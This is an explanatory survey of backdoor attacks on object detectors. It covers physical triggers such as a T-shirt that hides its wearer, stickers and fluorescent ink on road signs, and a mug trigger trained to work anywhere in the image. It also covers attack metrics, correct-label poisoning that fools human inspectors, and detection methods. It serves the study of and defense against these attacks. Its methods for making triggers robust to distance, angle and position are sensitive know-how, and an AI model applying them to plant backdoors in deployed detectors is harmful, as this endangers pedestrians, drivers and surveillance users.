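# Physical and location-flexible backdoor triggers in object detectors, and detecting them by comparing views

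## Object detectors and what a backdoor does to them

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, surveillance systems and robots rely on detectors. The people who build these systems seldom train a detector from scratch, because training takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing. They often download a finished model or pay someone else to train one.

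A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody hides in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a printed patch, a T-shirt or a mug. A backdoored detector finds cars and pedestrians about as well as a clean one until the trigger comes into view. It then misses objects, mislabels them or reports objects that do not exist.

### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

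The final list of boxes is short, but most detectors first produce a very long one. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, give the figures for a detector called SSD: 8,732 candidate boxes for an image of 300 by 300 pixels, of which about eight remain on average for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Two filters do the cutting. The first drops every candidate whose confidence lies under a low threshold, typically 0.05. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, and for that it needs a measure of how closely two boxes coincide. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

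$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

IoU runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes), and it falls quickly as the boxes shift apart. If one of two identical boxes slides sideways by a fifth of its width, the IoU drops to 0.67, and a slide of half its width lowers it to 0.33.

Non-maximum suppression deletes a candidate if its IoU with a more confident candidate of the same label exceeds a set threshold, usually 0.5. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a photograph of a bear yields four candidates: a "kite" at confidence 0.01 and three "bears" at 0.02, 0.73 and 0.92. The confidence filter removes the kite and the 0.02 bear. Suppression then removes the 0.73 box because it largely overlaps the 0.92 box, leaving one bear.

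Suppression compares only boxes with the same label, so a "stop sign" box and a "person" box around the same object can both survive it. The discarded candidates cover almost the whole image, so a backdoor can produce a false object just by raising the score of a candidate that would normally stay hidden, and can make a real object vanish by lowering scores. Cheng and colleagues give the same explanation for attacks that seem to move a box: the detector treats the original candidate as background and reports a neighbouring one instead.

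Detectors come in three broad families. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. This takes more computation but is usually more accurate. Transformer detectors such as DETR relate all parts of the image to one another and predict a fixed-size set of boxes. DETR's training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so the model does not need non-maximum suppression (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, *DETOUR*, 2026).

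### Who can plant a backdoor

Attackers differ in how much of the training they control. Weaker attackers can only poison data, by altering some of the images and labels in a dataset and releasing it. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which set out the main backdoor goals for detectors, assumes this kind of attacker, as does *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022). Stronger attackers train the detector themselves and hand it over. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume a malicious provider who publishes a ready-made detector for others to download. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that researchers have made detector backdoors work with both kinds of attacker, and also when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model.

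An attack that works for the stronger attacker may fail for the weaker one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues found in *BadDet+* (2026) that poisoned data alone often failed to plant a reliable backdoor, even when they raised the share of poisoned examples to the maximum. Success depended heavily on the detector's architecture.

Users who download a detector commonly fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own clean images, but this does not always remove a backdoor. Chan and colleagues backdoored detectors on COCO and then fine-tuned them on clean images from PASCAL VOC, another standard collection. The attack that creates false objects still worked in 92 to 94% of cases, and the one that makes people vanish worked in 51 to 63%. The success rate of attacks that change labels dropped to between 14 and 18%. Part of that drop may be due to differences in how the two datasets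 define their labels, since "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops in VOC but only televisions in COCO. The fine-tuned model relabelled just 5% of the "tv" objects but 38% of the cars. Label-changing attacks might therefore survive more often than the averages suggest when the user's classes match the attacker's more closely.

Defenses also differ in when they run and what access they need. Cheng and colleagues inspect a model before deployment, using its internal parameters and a few clean images of each class. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which performs test-time detection, meaning that it checks each incoming image while the model is in use. TRACE needs access only to the detector's outputs.

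### Why a trigger is not an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch can look much like a backdoor trigger and have the same effect, such as hiding the person who carries it, although the causes differ. An attacker computes the patch to exploit weaknesses in a normally trained model. This requires no tampering with training, but only specific patterns work. With a backdoor, the model learns to respond to the trigger during training, so the trigger can be almost anything. Chan and colleagues compared a chessboard pattern with pictures of a Pokéball, a sun and a watermelon and measured nearly the same success with each.

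Researchers can tell the two apart by showing the trigger to a clean detector. When Chan and colleagues did this with their disappearance trigger, fewer than 5% of the objects vanished, which also rules out the possibility that the trigger simply covered them up. This makes the defender's job harder, because a mug that acts as a trigger looks like any other mug. The defender has to find evidence of the backdoor in the detector's behaviour.

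### Four goals in one street scene

*BadDet* defined four attack goals. In an example street scene with a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign, the trigger is a small sticker and the attacker's chosen label is "person". A clean detector returns three correct boxes with or without the sticker.

| Goal | Where the sticker is | What the backdoored detector returns | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | On the empty road | The three correct boxes and a "person" around the sticker | One false box |
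| Regional misclassification | On the stop sign | The sign's box with the label "person" | One missing box, one false box |
| Global misclassification | Somewhere in the picture | The car and the sign both with the label "person" | Two missing boxes, two false boxes |
| Disappearance | On the pedestrian | Nothing where the pedestrian stands | One missing box |

A changed label counts as two errors because the box for the real object, with its real class, has gone, and a box for an object that does not exist has taken its place. Zhang and colleagues build their general definition on this observation, following an earlier version by Cheng and colleagues. Write $F$ for the detector, $x$ for the clean image and $x\oplus t$ for the same image with trigger $t$ in it. The attacked object has box $\hat{o}$ and class $\hat{y}$; the trigger sits at $o_t$, and the attacker's chosen class is $y_t$. Then:

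$$(\hat{o},\hat{y})\notin F(x\oplus t)$$

$$(M(o_t,\hat{o}),\,y_t)\in F(x\oplus t)$$

Under the first line, the real object is missing from the output. Under the second, the output contains a false object at the place given by the function $M$. Disappearance uses only the first line, while generation uses only the second, with $M=o_t$, so that the false box sits on the trigger. Misclassification uses both, with $M=\hat{o}$, and the global version applies them to every object that does not already have the attacker's label. The definition also covers an attack outside the *BadDet* list, in which the label stays correct but the box shifts to one side. In that case, $y_t=\hat{y}$ and $M$ adds a fixed offset to $\hat{o}$. Cheng and colleagues caution that the definition summarises known attacks and may not fit future ones.

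A backdoor can make a detector generate a false box more easily than it can make a real object disappear or be misclassified. Across two detectors and two datasets, Chan and colleagues reached success rates of 95 to 98% for generation, 55 to 80% for disappearance, and 47 to 88% for the two kinds of misclassification. They attribute the gap between generation and disappearance to what the model has to learn: generation only requires it to memorise what the trigger looks like, whereas disappearance requires the trigger to cancel the features of a real object. A false box is also easier to notice than a missing one, because a defender can examine it, while a missing box leaves no output where the detector went wrong.

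### Measuring an attack

The standard measure of a detector's quality is mean average precision (mAP). A returned box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object by more than a set IoU, often 0.5. Every other returned box, including duplicates, is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that no box matches is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, $TP/(TP+FP)$, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector found, $TP/(TP+FN)$. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Many papers also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers. For example, the clean DETR model that Liu and colleagues trained scores 72% at a threshold of 0.5 and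 54% on the stricter average.

mAP on clean images shows whether the backdoor has damaged the detector's ordinary performance, and so whether a buyer might notice. The usual measure of the attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the detector does what the attacker wants. Papers define a case differently. Chan and colleagues count triggers for generation and boxes for the other goals, and treat an object as vanished once its confidence drops below 0.5. Cheng and colleagues divide by the number of images. Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object at a time and count objects. Success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

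An attack can also fail despite a high ASR. For misclassification, ASR measures only whether the false label appeared, not whether the true label disappeared. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects for which the detector still reports the original class. They rebuilt the regional misclassification attack from *BadDet* on COCO and measured an ASR above 99% on three detectors. The TDR was 45% on Faster R-CNN, 58% on DINO (a successor of DETR) and 76% on FCOS, a one-stage detector. On FCOS, at least three quarters of the triggered objects must therefore have carried both labels. In the street scene, the detector would report the stop sign as both a "person" and a stop sign, and a car that acts on either box would still stop.

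For disappearance attacks, some researchers have relied instead on the fall in mAP on triggered images. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* reports that a backdoored Faster R-CNN scored 10.6% on these images, against 35.2% for a clean model on images with the same patches. This comparison controls for the effect of the patches themselves, so it shows that the backdoor harmed detection, but it does not show that objects vanished, because false boxes also lower mAP. Suppose a test image contains one pedestrian, and the detector returns a correct box at confidence 0.6 and two false "person" boxes at 0.9. The correct box ranks third, where precision is only one third, so average precision falls from 1 to 0.33 even though the detector still finds the pedestrian.

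When Dunnett and colleagues re-ran the untargeted attack, a low mAP did not always mean that most objects had disappeared. On Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images was below 4%, but only 44% of the triggered objects had disappeared. On FCOS, mAP was below 5% and 29% had disappeared. On DINO, mAP was also very low, and 98% had disappeared. The outputs also contained duplicate detections and phantom boxes beside the targets. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, still used mAP to select backdoored models for their tests. They included a model if its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 stayed high on clean images and fell below 5% on triggered ones. This rule excludes attacks that have no effect, but a model that passes as a disappearance attack may partly be producing extra boxes.

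### Measuring a defence

Defences have their own measures, and here a "positive" is an image, or sometimes a whole model, that the defence flags as suspicious. The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ at one fixed threshold:

$$F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

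A defence can get a fairly high F1 score without distinguishing triggered images from clean ones. If half of the test images contain a trigger, a defence that flags every image has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Scores near that value are therefore little evidence that a defence works.

AUROC needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can also fall far below 0.5. Wang and colleagues, who score whole models rather than images, tested an older method against an attack that fills the scene with false boxes and measured an AUROC of 0.00. The method had scored every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one, so its scores did separate the two groups, but in the opposite direction from what its designers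 expected.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it also doesn't show whether any single threshold would work in practice. For their main accuracy figures, Wang and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the models they were testing, which gives each method its best case. A camera owner has to set the threshold beforehand. Triggers are rare, so nearly all frames are clean, and at ten frames per second a false positive rate of 1% produces about 360 false alarms an hour.

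## Everyday objects as triggers: what filmed tests show

Most of the success rates given so far come from digital triggers, which are patterns that researchers paste into an image file before passing it to the detector. An attacker using a physical trigger has to put an object in front of the camera, which must record it clearly enough for the trigger to work. Two groups of researchers have filmed such attacks at length, one with a T-shirt and the other with stickers on road signs and cars, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

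### What a camera does to a trigger

A pasted trigger can have the same colours and the same sharp edges in every image, whereas a real object looks a little different in almost every frame. The effect of distance is easy to calculate. If an object has width $W$ and stands at distance $Z$ from the camera, its width in pixels is about

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. For a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, $f$ is about 1,660. A logo 20 cm wide then covers about 330 pixels at 1 metre and 33 pixels at 10 metres. Detectors usually shrink the frame before they process it. The YOLO models in the T-shirt tests take images of 416 by 416 pixels, which would leave the logo about 72 pixels wide at 1 metre and only 7 at 10 metres.

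A flat logo turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide as it does from the front. Cloth folds and stretches, and an arm or another person may cover part of the pattern. Backlight darkens the colours. Low light adds noise and requires a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A car at 80 km/h travels 22 cm in a hundredth of a second. A backdoor has to respond to all these versions of the trigger and still ignore objects that merely resemble it.

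Adversarial patches are much less effective under these conditions. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected earlier results for printed patches meant to hide a person from YOLOv2. A patch on cardboard worked in 19% of cases indoors and 17% outdoors, while a patch on a T-shirt worked in 64% indoors and 47% outdoors.

A backdoor attacker has an advantage here because the training images can show the trigger as a camera records it. This approach had already worked on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports successful attacks on three face-recognition models trained on unedited photographs of real trigger objects. Detectors are harder to attack because the trigger and the object it affects may fill only a small part of the scene.

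### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Ma and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50 and used it as the trigger for a disappearance attack. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) adds tests with other blue shirts and an analysis of attackers who only supply training data. Its test videos and main success rates are the same as in the first paper, so it is not an independent replication.

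The researchers made their poisoned images by filming volunteers in the blue shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, then drawing boxes around everybody except the person in blue. These images made up about 3% of the training set. The detector learned from them to treat a person in the blue shirt as background but still detect people in the other colours.

They tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet (a one-stage model like YOLO) on 19 videos they filmed with a phone, about 11,800 frames in all. No one who wore the trigger in the videos had appeared in the training images. The attack counted as successful in a frame if no "person" box overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5, even if the detector had drawn a badly placed box for the wearer.

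The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage, averaged over the videos of each scene. It leaves out one video in which the bear never faces the camera, and two that the researchers filmed later in an indoor crowd.

| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | CenterNet after the user's retraining | Faster R-CNN trained by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 2–3 people | 1–2 m | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 100 | 89.2 |
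| Corridor, partly backlit | up to 5 m | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 67.7 | 98.7 |
| Camera circling a standing person | up to 1 m | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 |
| Outdoors in sunshine, 2–6 people | up to 7 m | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 70.8 | 95.0 |
| Car-park ramp, dark to bright | up to 8 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 100 |
| Outdoors, more than 10 people moving | up to 10 m | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 67.1 | 88.5 |
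| All 16 videos | | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 94.0 |

Crowds and movement made little difference to the one-stage detectors. The attack on YOLOv3 succeeded least often at close range indoors, in two videos where the wearer turned on the spot (89% and 83%). All three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in every frame of the two extra videos, which were filmed in poor light with bystanders who did not know about the experiment. However, the wearer in those videos stayed within 4 metres and faced the camera almost directly, which favoured the attacker.

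The high rates at long range depended on what the training images showed. Trained on the first set of poisoned images, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, but in only 58% in one of the outdoor crowd videos. After the researchers added a few photographs taken in poor light and from far away, the average rose to 98% and the rate in the crowd video to 100%. They conclude that distance and lighting matter most, because these determine how clearly the camera records the bear. The final figures therefore come from a backdoor the researchers had already adjusted to difficult conditions like those in the test.

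The trigger shirt hides its wearer from the detector when the camera is in front, but not when it is behind. In one video the camera moves from behind the wearer round to the front, and the success rate is still close to 100%. Yet Ma and colleagues also report that the detector found the wearer whenever the bear was out of sight, and they cite this video as an example. Both statements can be true only if the success rate excludes the frames in which the bear was hidden. In the video that the table omits, people walk away from the camera, and the detector missed the person in the trigger shirt in only 5 of 661 frames.

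Neighbouring frames at 60 frames per second are nearly identical, so the 11,800 frames amount to 19 short scenes with one shirt and one model of phone. Ma and colleagues do not report how often a clean detector misses the same people. The main evidence that the shirt caused the misses is that the backdoored detectors still found the other people in the scene, including those wearing the same shirt in other colours. Five students also took turns wearing the blue shirt, and CenterNet missed whoever had it on.

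The success rate per frame is also a poor guide to whether a person gets past a whole system. A detector that misses someone in 98% of frames at 60 frames per second detects them about once a second on average. One detection may be enough to set off an intruder alarm, while a car that brakes only after several detections in a row might never react.

### Success by route of attack

The YOLO results and the first CenterNet column come from poisoned data alone, so an attacker who only supplies images could have produced them. The same data largely failed on Faster R-CNN, where the average success rate was 14%. Even that average overstates how well the attack usually worked, because it comes mostly from two car-park videos with rates of 89% and 81%, while the other 14 videos averaged 4%. Both car-park videos begin in low light, where a clean detector might also miss people.

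Ma and colleagues trace this resistance to the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which separates regions that may hold an object from background. Training treats an unlabelled wearer as background, but it uses only a random sample of background regions and often skips the wearer. When the researchers controlled the training as well as the data, they raised the average to 94% with the same share of poisoned images.

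In the third route, a user downloads a backdoored pretrained CenterNet and retrains it on clean images to add two new classes, elephants and stop signs. Retraining lowered the attack's average success rate from 99% to 78.5%. In the four videos filmed within 2 metres, the shirt still triggered the backdoor in every frame. In the other twelve, where the shirt appeared smaller, the success rate averaged 71%, with a low of 53%. A user who tested the retrained model only from far away would therefore underestimate how much of the backdoor remained.

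### Why clean validation images do not reveal the backdoor

A buyer would normally test a detector on held-out labelled images. Ma and colleagues did this with the PASCAL VOC test images and found almost no difference between clean and backdoored models. YOLOv3 had an mAP of 86.2% clean and 86.1% backdoored. CenterNet had 76.5% in both cases, and the backdoored YOLOv4 scored about one point higher than the clean one. Average precision for "person", the only class the attack affects, changed by less than one point in all three detectors.

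The test images do not contain the shirt, so adding more like them would not reveal the backdoor. Even if a few photographs of the shirt got in by chance, the effect of the missed people on the scores would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two trained models. For example, average precision for "cow" rose by more than five points on the backdoored YOLOv4, and for "plant" it fell by almost five on the backdoored CenterNet, although the attack does not involve cows or plants.

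Requiring both the colour and the picture makes accidental discovery even less likely, because a plain blue shirt does not set off the backdoor. But when Ma and colleagues filmed three blue shirts with other pictures, the detector missed the wearer in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. They attribute the 14.5% to the training images, which included the bear on other colours but no other pictures on blue. A tester who happened to film the second shirt would have seen the detector lose and regain the wearer for no obvious reason. Attackers can suppress such false activations by training on more lookalikes, but they have to think of the lookalikes first.

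### Stickers on road signs and cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, filmed under harder conditions. Their test set has 44 videos and over 32,000 frames, some without a trigger as a control. They filmed road signs from 10 to 60 metres away with a phone mounted on a dashboard, driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. The triggers for the signs were a Post-it note and a flower sticker. They fixed the note at the top of the sign, at the bottom, or outside it. For vehicles, they flew a drone about 20 metres above moving cars that carried one of two other stickers on top. They filmed at different times of day, in direct sun and in shade.

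The main finding is that digitally pasting a trigger into training images, the usual method, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in this footage, although it works on classifiers. A high success rate on edited test images is therefore weak evidence of a threat on the road.

They then built their own attack, MORPHING, which succeeded on the same kind of footage. In their demonstration videos, the detector reads eight types of sign, including stop and give-way signs, as a 110 km/h limit when the trigger is on them. It also labels cars as motorcycles, and in other clips it fails to detect signs at all. These clips are examples and do not show how often the attack works.

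MORPHING uses a separate collection of photographs in which the trigger is physically present, and adds extra objects bearing the trigger to empty parts of the training scenes. The detector therefore learns from photographed triggers in many positions. The method needs both that collection and training scenes with enough empty space. According to Doan and colleagues, it also works when every poisoned image has correct labels or when the trigger in the training images is invisible to people.

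The negative finding about digital triggers may be too broad. When Dunnett and colleagues retested digital poisoning on photographs of real signs, attacks that mislabel objects often still worked with the physical trigger, but attacks that make objects disappear mostly worked poorly.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used data poisoning, but in different ways. Ma and colleagues trained on images of the real shirt, with its real folds and lighting. The attack that failed for Doan and colleagues used pasted patterns, while MORPHING, which succeeded, also drew on photographs of real triggers. In both studies, the backdoor worked in front of a camera when the training images had shown the trigger as it appears on camera.

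Trigger size probably also explains part of the difference. The shirt covers much of the person it hides, and the camera was never more than about 10 metres away. An ordinary Post-it note is 7.6 cm wide. With a 60-degree lens and the dashboard camera's 3,840-pixel-wide frames, it would span about 25 pixels at 10 metres and 4 at 60 metres, before the detector shrinks the image. The phone in the T-shirt tests was mostly still, while the dashboard camera moved at up to 80 km/h.

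The two studies differ in all of these factors at once, so they cannot show how much each one contributes. A direct test would paste a picture of the bear shirt onto people in ordinary training images and run the resulting detector on the T-shirt videos. If the attack still worked, size and distance would be the better explanation for the failure on road signs. Otherwise, the cause would be the pasting.

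Tests with thermal cameras suggest that a backdoor attack can succeed about as often in real scenes as on digital images. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin and colleagues (2024) designed triggers based on temperature and tested them at a traffic intersection and in a car park. Their best success rate was 98.4% in these scenes and 98.2% on digital benchmarks. Infrared images are greyscale and record heat, so changes in visible light and colour should affect them less than ordinary images. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary cameras.

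### Poisoned images with correct labels

An inspector could catch the poisoned images in the T-shirt study by eye, since a clearly visible person has no box. *TransCAB* (2022), by several of the same researchers, removes this clue by exploiting the way training software automatically shrinks large photographs. An inspector who checks the full-size image sees an ordinary scene with correct boxes and labels, but the detector learns from the shrunken copy, which shows a different scene where a person in the trigger shirt has no box.

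*TransCAB* reports success rates above 90% in various real scenes when 0.14% of the training images are poisoned, or about 20 in a set of 14,000. Images poisoned for one detector also planted the backdoor in another. The tests covered two attack goals, disappearance and misclassification, on the same four detectors as the T-shirt study.

Including Faster R-CNN seems at odds with its resistance to poisoned data. Ma and colleagues later wrote that, with so few poisoned images, the attack works only on one-stage detectors. The difference between the attack's two goals, misclassification and disappearance, may explain the discrepancy. In misclassification, the person in the shirt keeps a box but gets a false label such as "dining table", so the first stage of Faster R-CNN doesn't have to learn to ignore anyone. This would fit the demonstration video for *TransCAB*, which shows misclassification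 on Faster R-CNN and disappearance on YOLOv4.

The attack works only if the attacker knows in advance what size the training software will shrink the images to and which scaling method it uses. These settings are often public defaults, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a user can defeat the attack by resizing every image twice at random before training.

### Triggers that appear on demand

A shirt or sticker triggers the backdoor for as long as it is in view. A sticker on a road sign therefore affects every passing car that runs the backdoored model, and anyone who notices it can peel it off before the intended car arrives. *FIGhost* (2025) identifies this lack of control over timing as a general limit of physical triggers, including stickers, traffic cones and footballs. It cites an earlier attack that used laser points, which an attacker can aim from a distance.

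*FIGhost* uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs. Such ink can be almost invisible in ordinary light and glow under an ultraviolet lamp, so an attacker can mark a sign in advance and make the trigger visible when a particular car approaches. Someone who inspects the sign in daylight might not find the ink.

Timing also affects whether comparing frames can reveal the attack. A person who walks into view in the trigger shirt may be missing from the detector's output from the first frame, so there is no earlier detection to compare with. If a lamp lights up the ink while a car is approaching, the detector may have read the sign correctly in the preceding frames, and a comparison between frames could pick up the sudden change.

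## How a backdoor comes to ignore position, size and viewing angle

The backdoors that worked on film responded to a trigger at many positions and distances. But if the trigger appears in only one place and at one size during training, the backdoor usually works only near that place and size.

Researchers first measured this in image classifiers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) put a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in one corner of 32-by-32-pixel images. Moving the trigger two or three pixels at test time cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the trigger also weakened it, but brightening it made no difference. They then trained new classifiers on poisoned images flipped and shrunk at random, and these backdoors survived the same changes at test time in nearly every case. When they photographed a few printed images from near and far, the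 classifier with the varied training gave the attacker's label for every photograph, while the one with standard training never did.

### A trigger trained in one corner

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on DETR, the transformer detector. Their backdoor was meant to relabel every object in the picture as a "person", and training always showed the trigger, a square patch, in the top left corner. They then moved the patch over a grid of 144 positions, 50 pixels apart, in images of 640 by 640 pixels. Success spread a little way from the trained position to its neighbours, which they call the trigger radiating effect (TRE). They use the same name for the average success rate over all $n$ positions:

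$$\mathrm{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ASR}_i$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}_i$ is the attack success rate with the trigger at position $i$. For patches between 10 and 40 pixels wide, the average was only 3.6 to 4.4%. A trigger that always worked at about six of the 144 positions and never at the others would have a similar average.

The trigger worked better close to the corner. Within an 80-by-80-pixel area, average success rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch to 51.3% for a 50-pixel patch. But this comparison favours large patches. With the step sizes that Liu and colleagues report, the 50-pixel patch moved at most 26 pixels in each direction, so it always overlapped the place where the detector had learned it, while the 10-pixel patch moved up to 65 pixels.

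Changing the size also weakened the attack, even when the patch stayed in its corner. A detector trained on a 50-pixel patch responded to that size in 87% of cases. Success fell to about 70% when the patch was twice as wide and to below 10% when it was a fifth as wide. A real object appears a fifth as wide when it is five times as far from the camera.

Training with the patch in two alternating places raised the average over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair. Some of this gain may come from geometry, because a place in the middle of the image has neighbours on all sides and a corner does not. But a pair of opposite corners also reached at least 17%, when two corners working independently would be expected to score about 12%, so the second place seems to have taught the detector something more general about the trigger. Positions far from both trained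 places still worked poorly.

### Why the response stays local

A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so moving a pattern moves the filters' response with it. In principle, the network should therefore recognise the pattern equally well anywhere. But filters at the border extend past the image, and the software usually fills the gap with zeros. The network can use these zeros to infer where a pattern is, so recognition can still depend on position.

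*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows the effect with a task in which position should not matter. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. When the test images reversed this, one common type of network confused the two classes completely, because it had learned only their positions. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that padding with zeros gives a network more information about position than padding by reflecting, repeating or wrapping the image.

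A patch in the corner of an image touches two borders, so a detector can learn "this pattern in the corner" as easily as "this pattern". If the patch never appears elsewhere in the training data, training does not favor the second rule.

Size matters because detectors shrink the image as they process it. DETR normally reduces each side by a factor of 32, so an image of 640 by 640 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 20 cells. A 10-pixel patch fills about a tenth of one cell and can easily get lost, while a 50-pixel patch spreads over several. Many other detectors keep several grids, using fine ones for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. A trigger learned on one grid may produce a different pattern on another. Each cell also depends on a surrounding region of the image, called its receptive field, so moving the trigger changes which cells it affects and which surroundings it is mixed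 with. Turning the trigger changes the direction of its edges, which the filters are sensitive to.

DETR's transformer adds attention, which lets every cell draw on information from every other cell. A patch in the corner can change the label of a car on the far side of the picture once the detector recognises the patch as a trigger. But attention does not ensure that the detector recognises the trigger everywhere. DETR attaches a position code to each cell, so the same patch produces a different signal in another place.

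Exact alignment with the cells seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues moved the patch around a small area beside the trained corner in steps of two, three and four pixels, and the average success rate was about 83% for each step size. They did not separately measure how much receptive fields, feature scales and attention contribute to the overall loss.

### Training with a mug seen from many sides

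An attacker can vary the trigger's position, size and orientation across the training images, so that a rule tied to one corner no longer predicts the attacker's labels. The poisoned images then have only the trigger in common, so the detector learns to respond to the trigger itself.

Liu and colleagues apply this idea in their attack, DETOUR (April 2026). They photographed a mug from many sides and pasted it into training images at random viewing angles, sizes and positions. For comparison, they trained detectors with an ordinary patch that was always in the corner. The table gives success rates in percent for triggers 50 pixels wide, first in the corner alone and then averaged over the whole image.

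| Goal of the attack | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, all positions | Mug, corner | Mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects get the attacker's label | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Objects get the label of another class | 84.8 | 7.3 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| False objects with the attacker's label | 100 | 27.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| False objects with random labels | 100 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| All objects vanish | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
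| Objects of one class vanish | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Average | 94.4 | 20.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

The two attacks look equally strong in the corner, so testing only at the trained position would not reveal the difference. The fixed patch transferred best to new positions when it was used to create false objects.

The success rates for label changes use a lenient measure. Liu and colleagues' formulas count an image as a success if at least one of its objects gets a wrong label, even if the detector labels the others correctly. For disappearance, every attacked object in the image has to vanish. The backdoor usually lowered the detector's ordinary accuracy only slightly. For five of the six goals, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 stayed within about two points of the clean model's 72.2%. For the sixth, false objects with random labels, it dropped to 64.4%, which a buyer might notice.

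Liu and colleagues tested the mug, a real object, only by pasting photographs of it into other images. They describe a single set of photographs, so the detector had apparently already seen the test views in training. The two mug sizes tested, 50 and 70 pixels, also correspond to a narrow range of distances. In a 640-pixel-wide image from a 60-degree lens, a mug 10 cm wide would have those widths at about 1.1 and 0.8 metres from the camera. DETOUR thus shows that a backdoor can work almost anywhere in the picture, but not whether a camera across the room would record the mug clearly enough to trigger it.

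### Matching the trigger to the size of the object

Varying the trigger's size in training helps a backdoor work at different distances, and in earlier work this alone raised the success rate. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 to miss people who wear a picture of a face. With triggers of one fixed size, between 20 and 120 pixels, the attack succeeded 31 to 50% of the time. Scaling the trigger to each person in the training images, so that distant people carried smaller triggers than close ones, as in a real scene, raised the rate to 86%.

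*BadDet+* reports a similar comparison for *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. To create false objects, the attack places the trigger on real objects of the chosen class. These objects occur in many parts of the training images, so the trigger's position varies, but its size stays the same. *BadDet+* retested the version that makes objects disappear, using Faster R-CNN. The success rate fell from 62% with the trained size to 38% when the trigger was scaled to the object. Training with random sizes kept both figures at about 62%.

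Qian and colleagues added a second kind of variation. During training, they repeatedly computed the disturbance that would most weaken the trigger and taught the detector to respond to the disturbed version as well. They tested the result on simulated people in a 3D scene, where they could change one condition at a time:

| Condition | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with varied training |
|---|---|---|
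| 2 m away | 91.7 | 100 |
| 7 m away | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 12 m away | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Facing the camera | 91.7 | 100 |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 20.8 | 75.0 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 4.2 | 29.2 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably rests on only 24 images, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Varied training helped most with distance, while a 60-degree turn made the backdoor fail in most cases. The training had varied size and image noise, neither of which shows the detector what a shirt looks like from the side.

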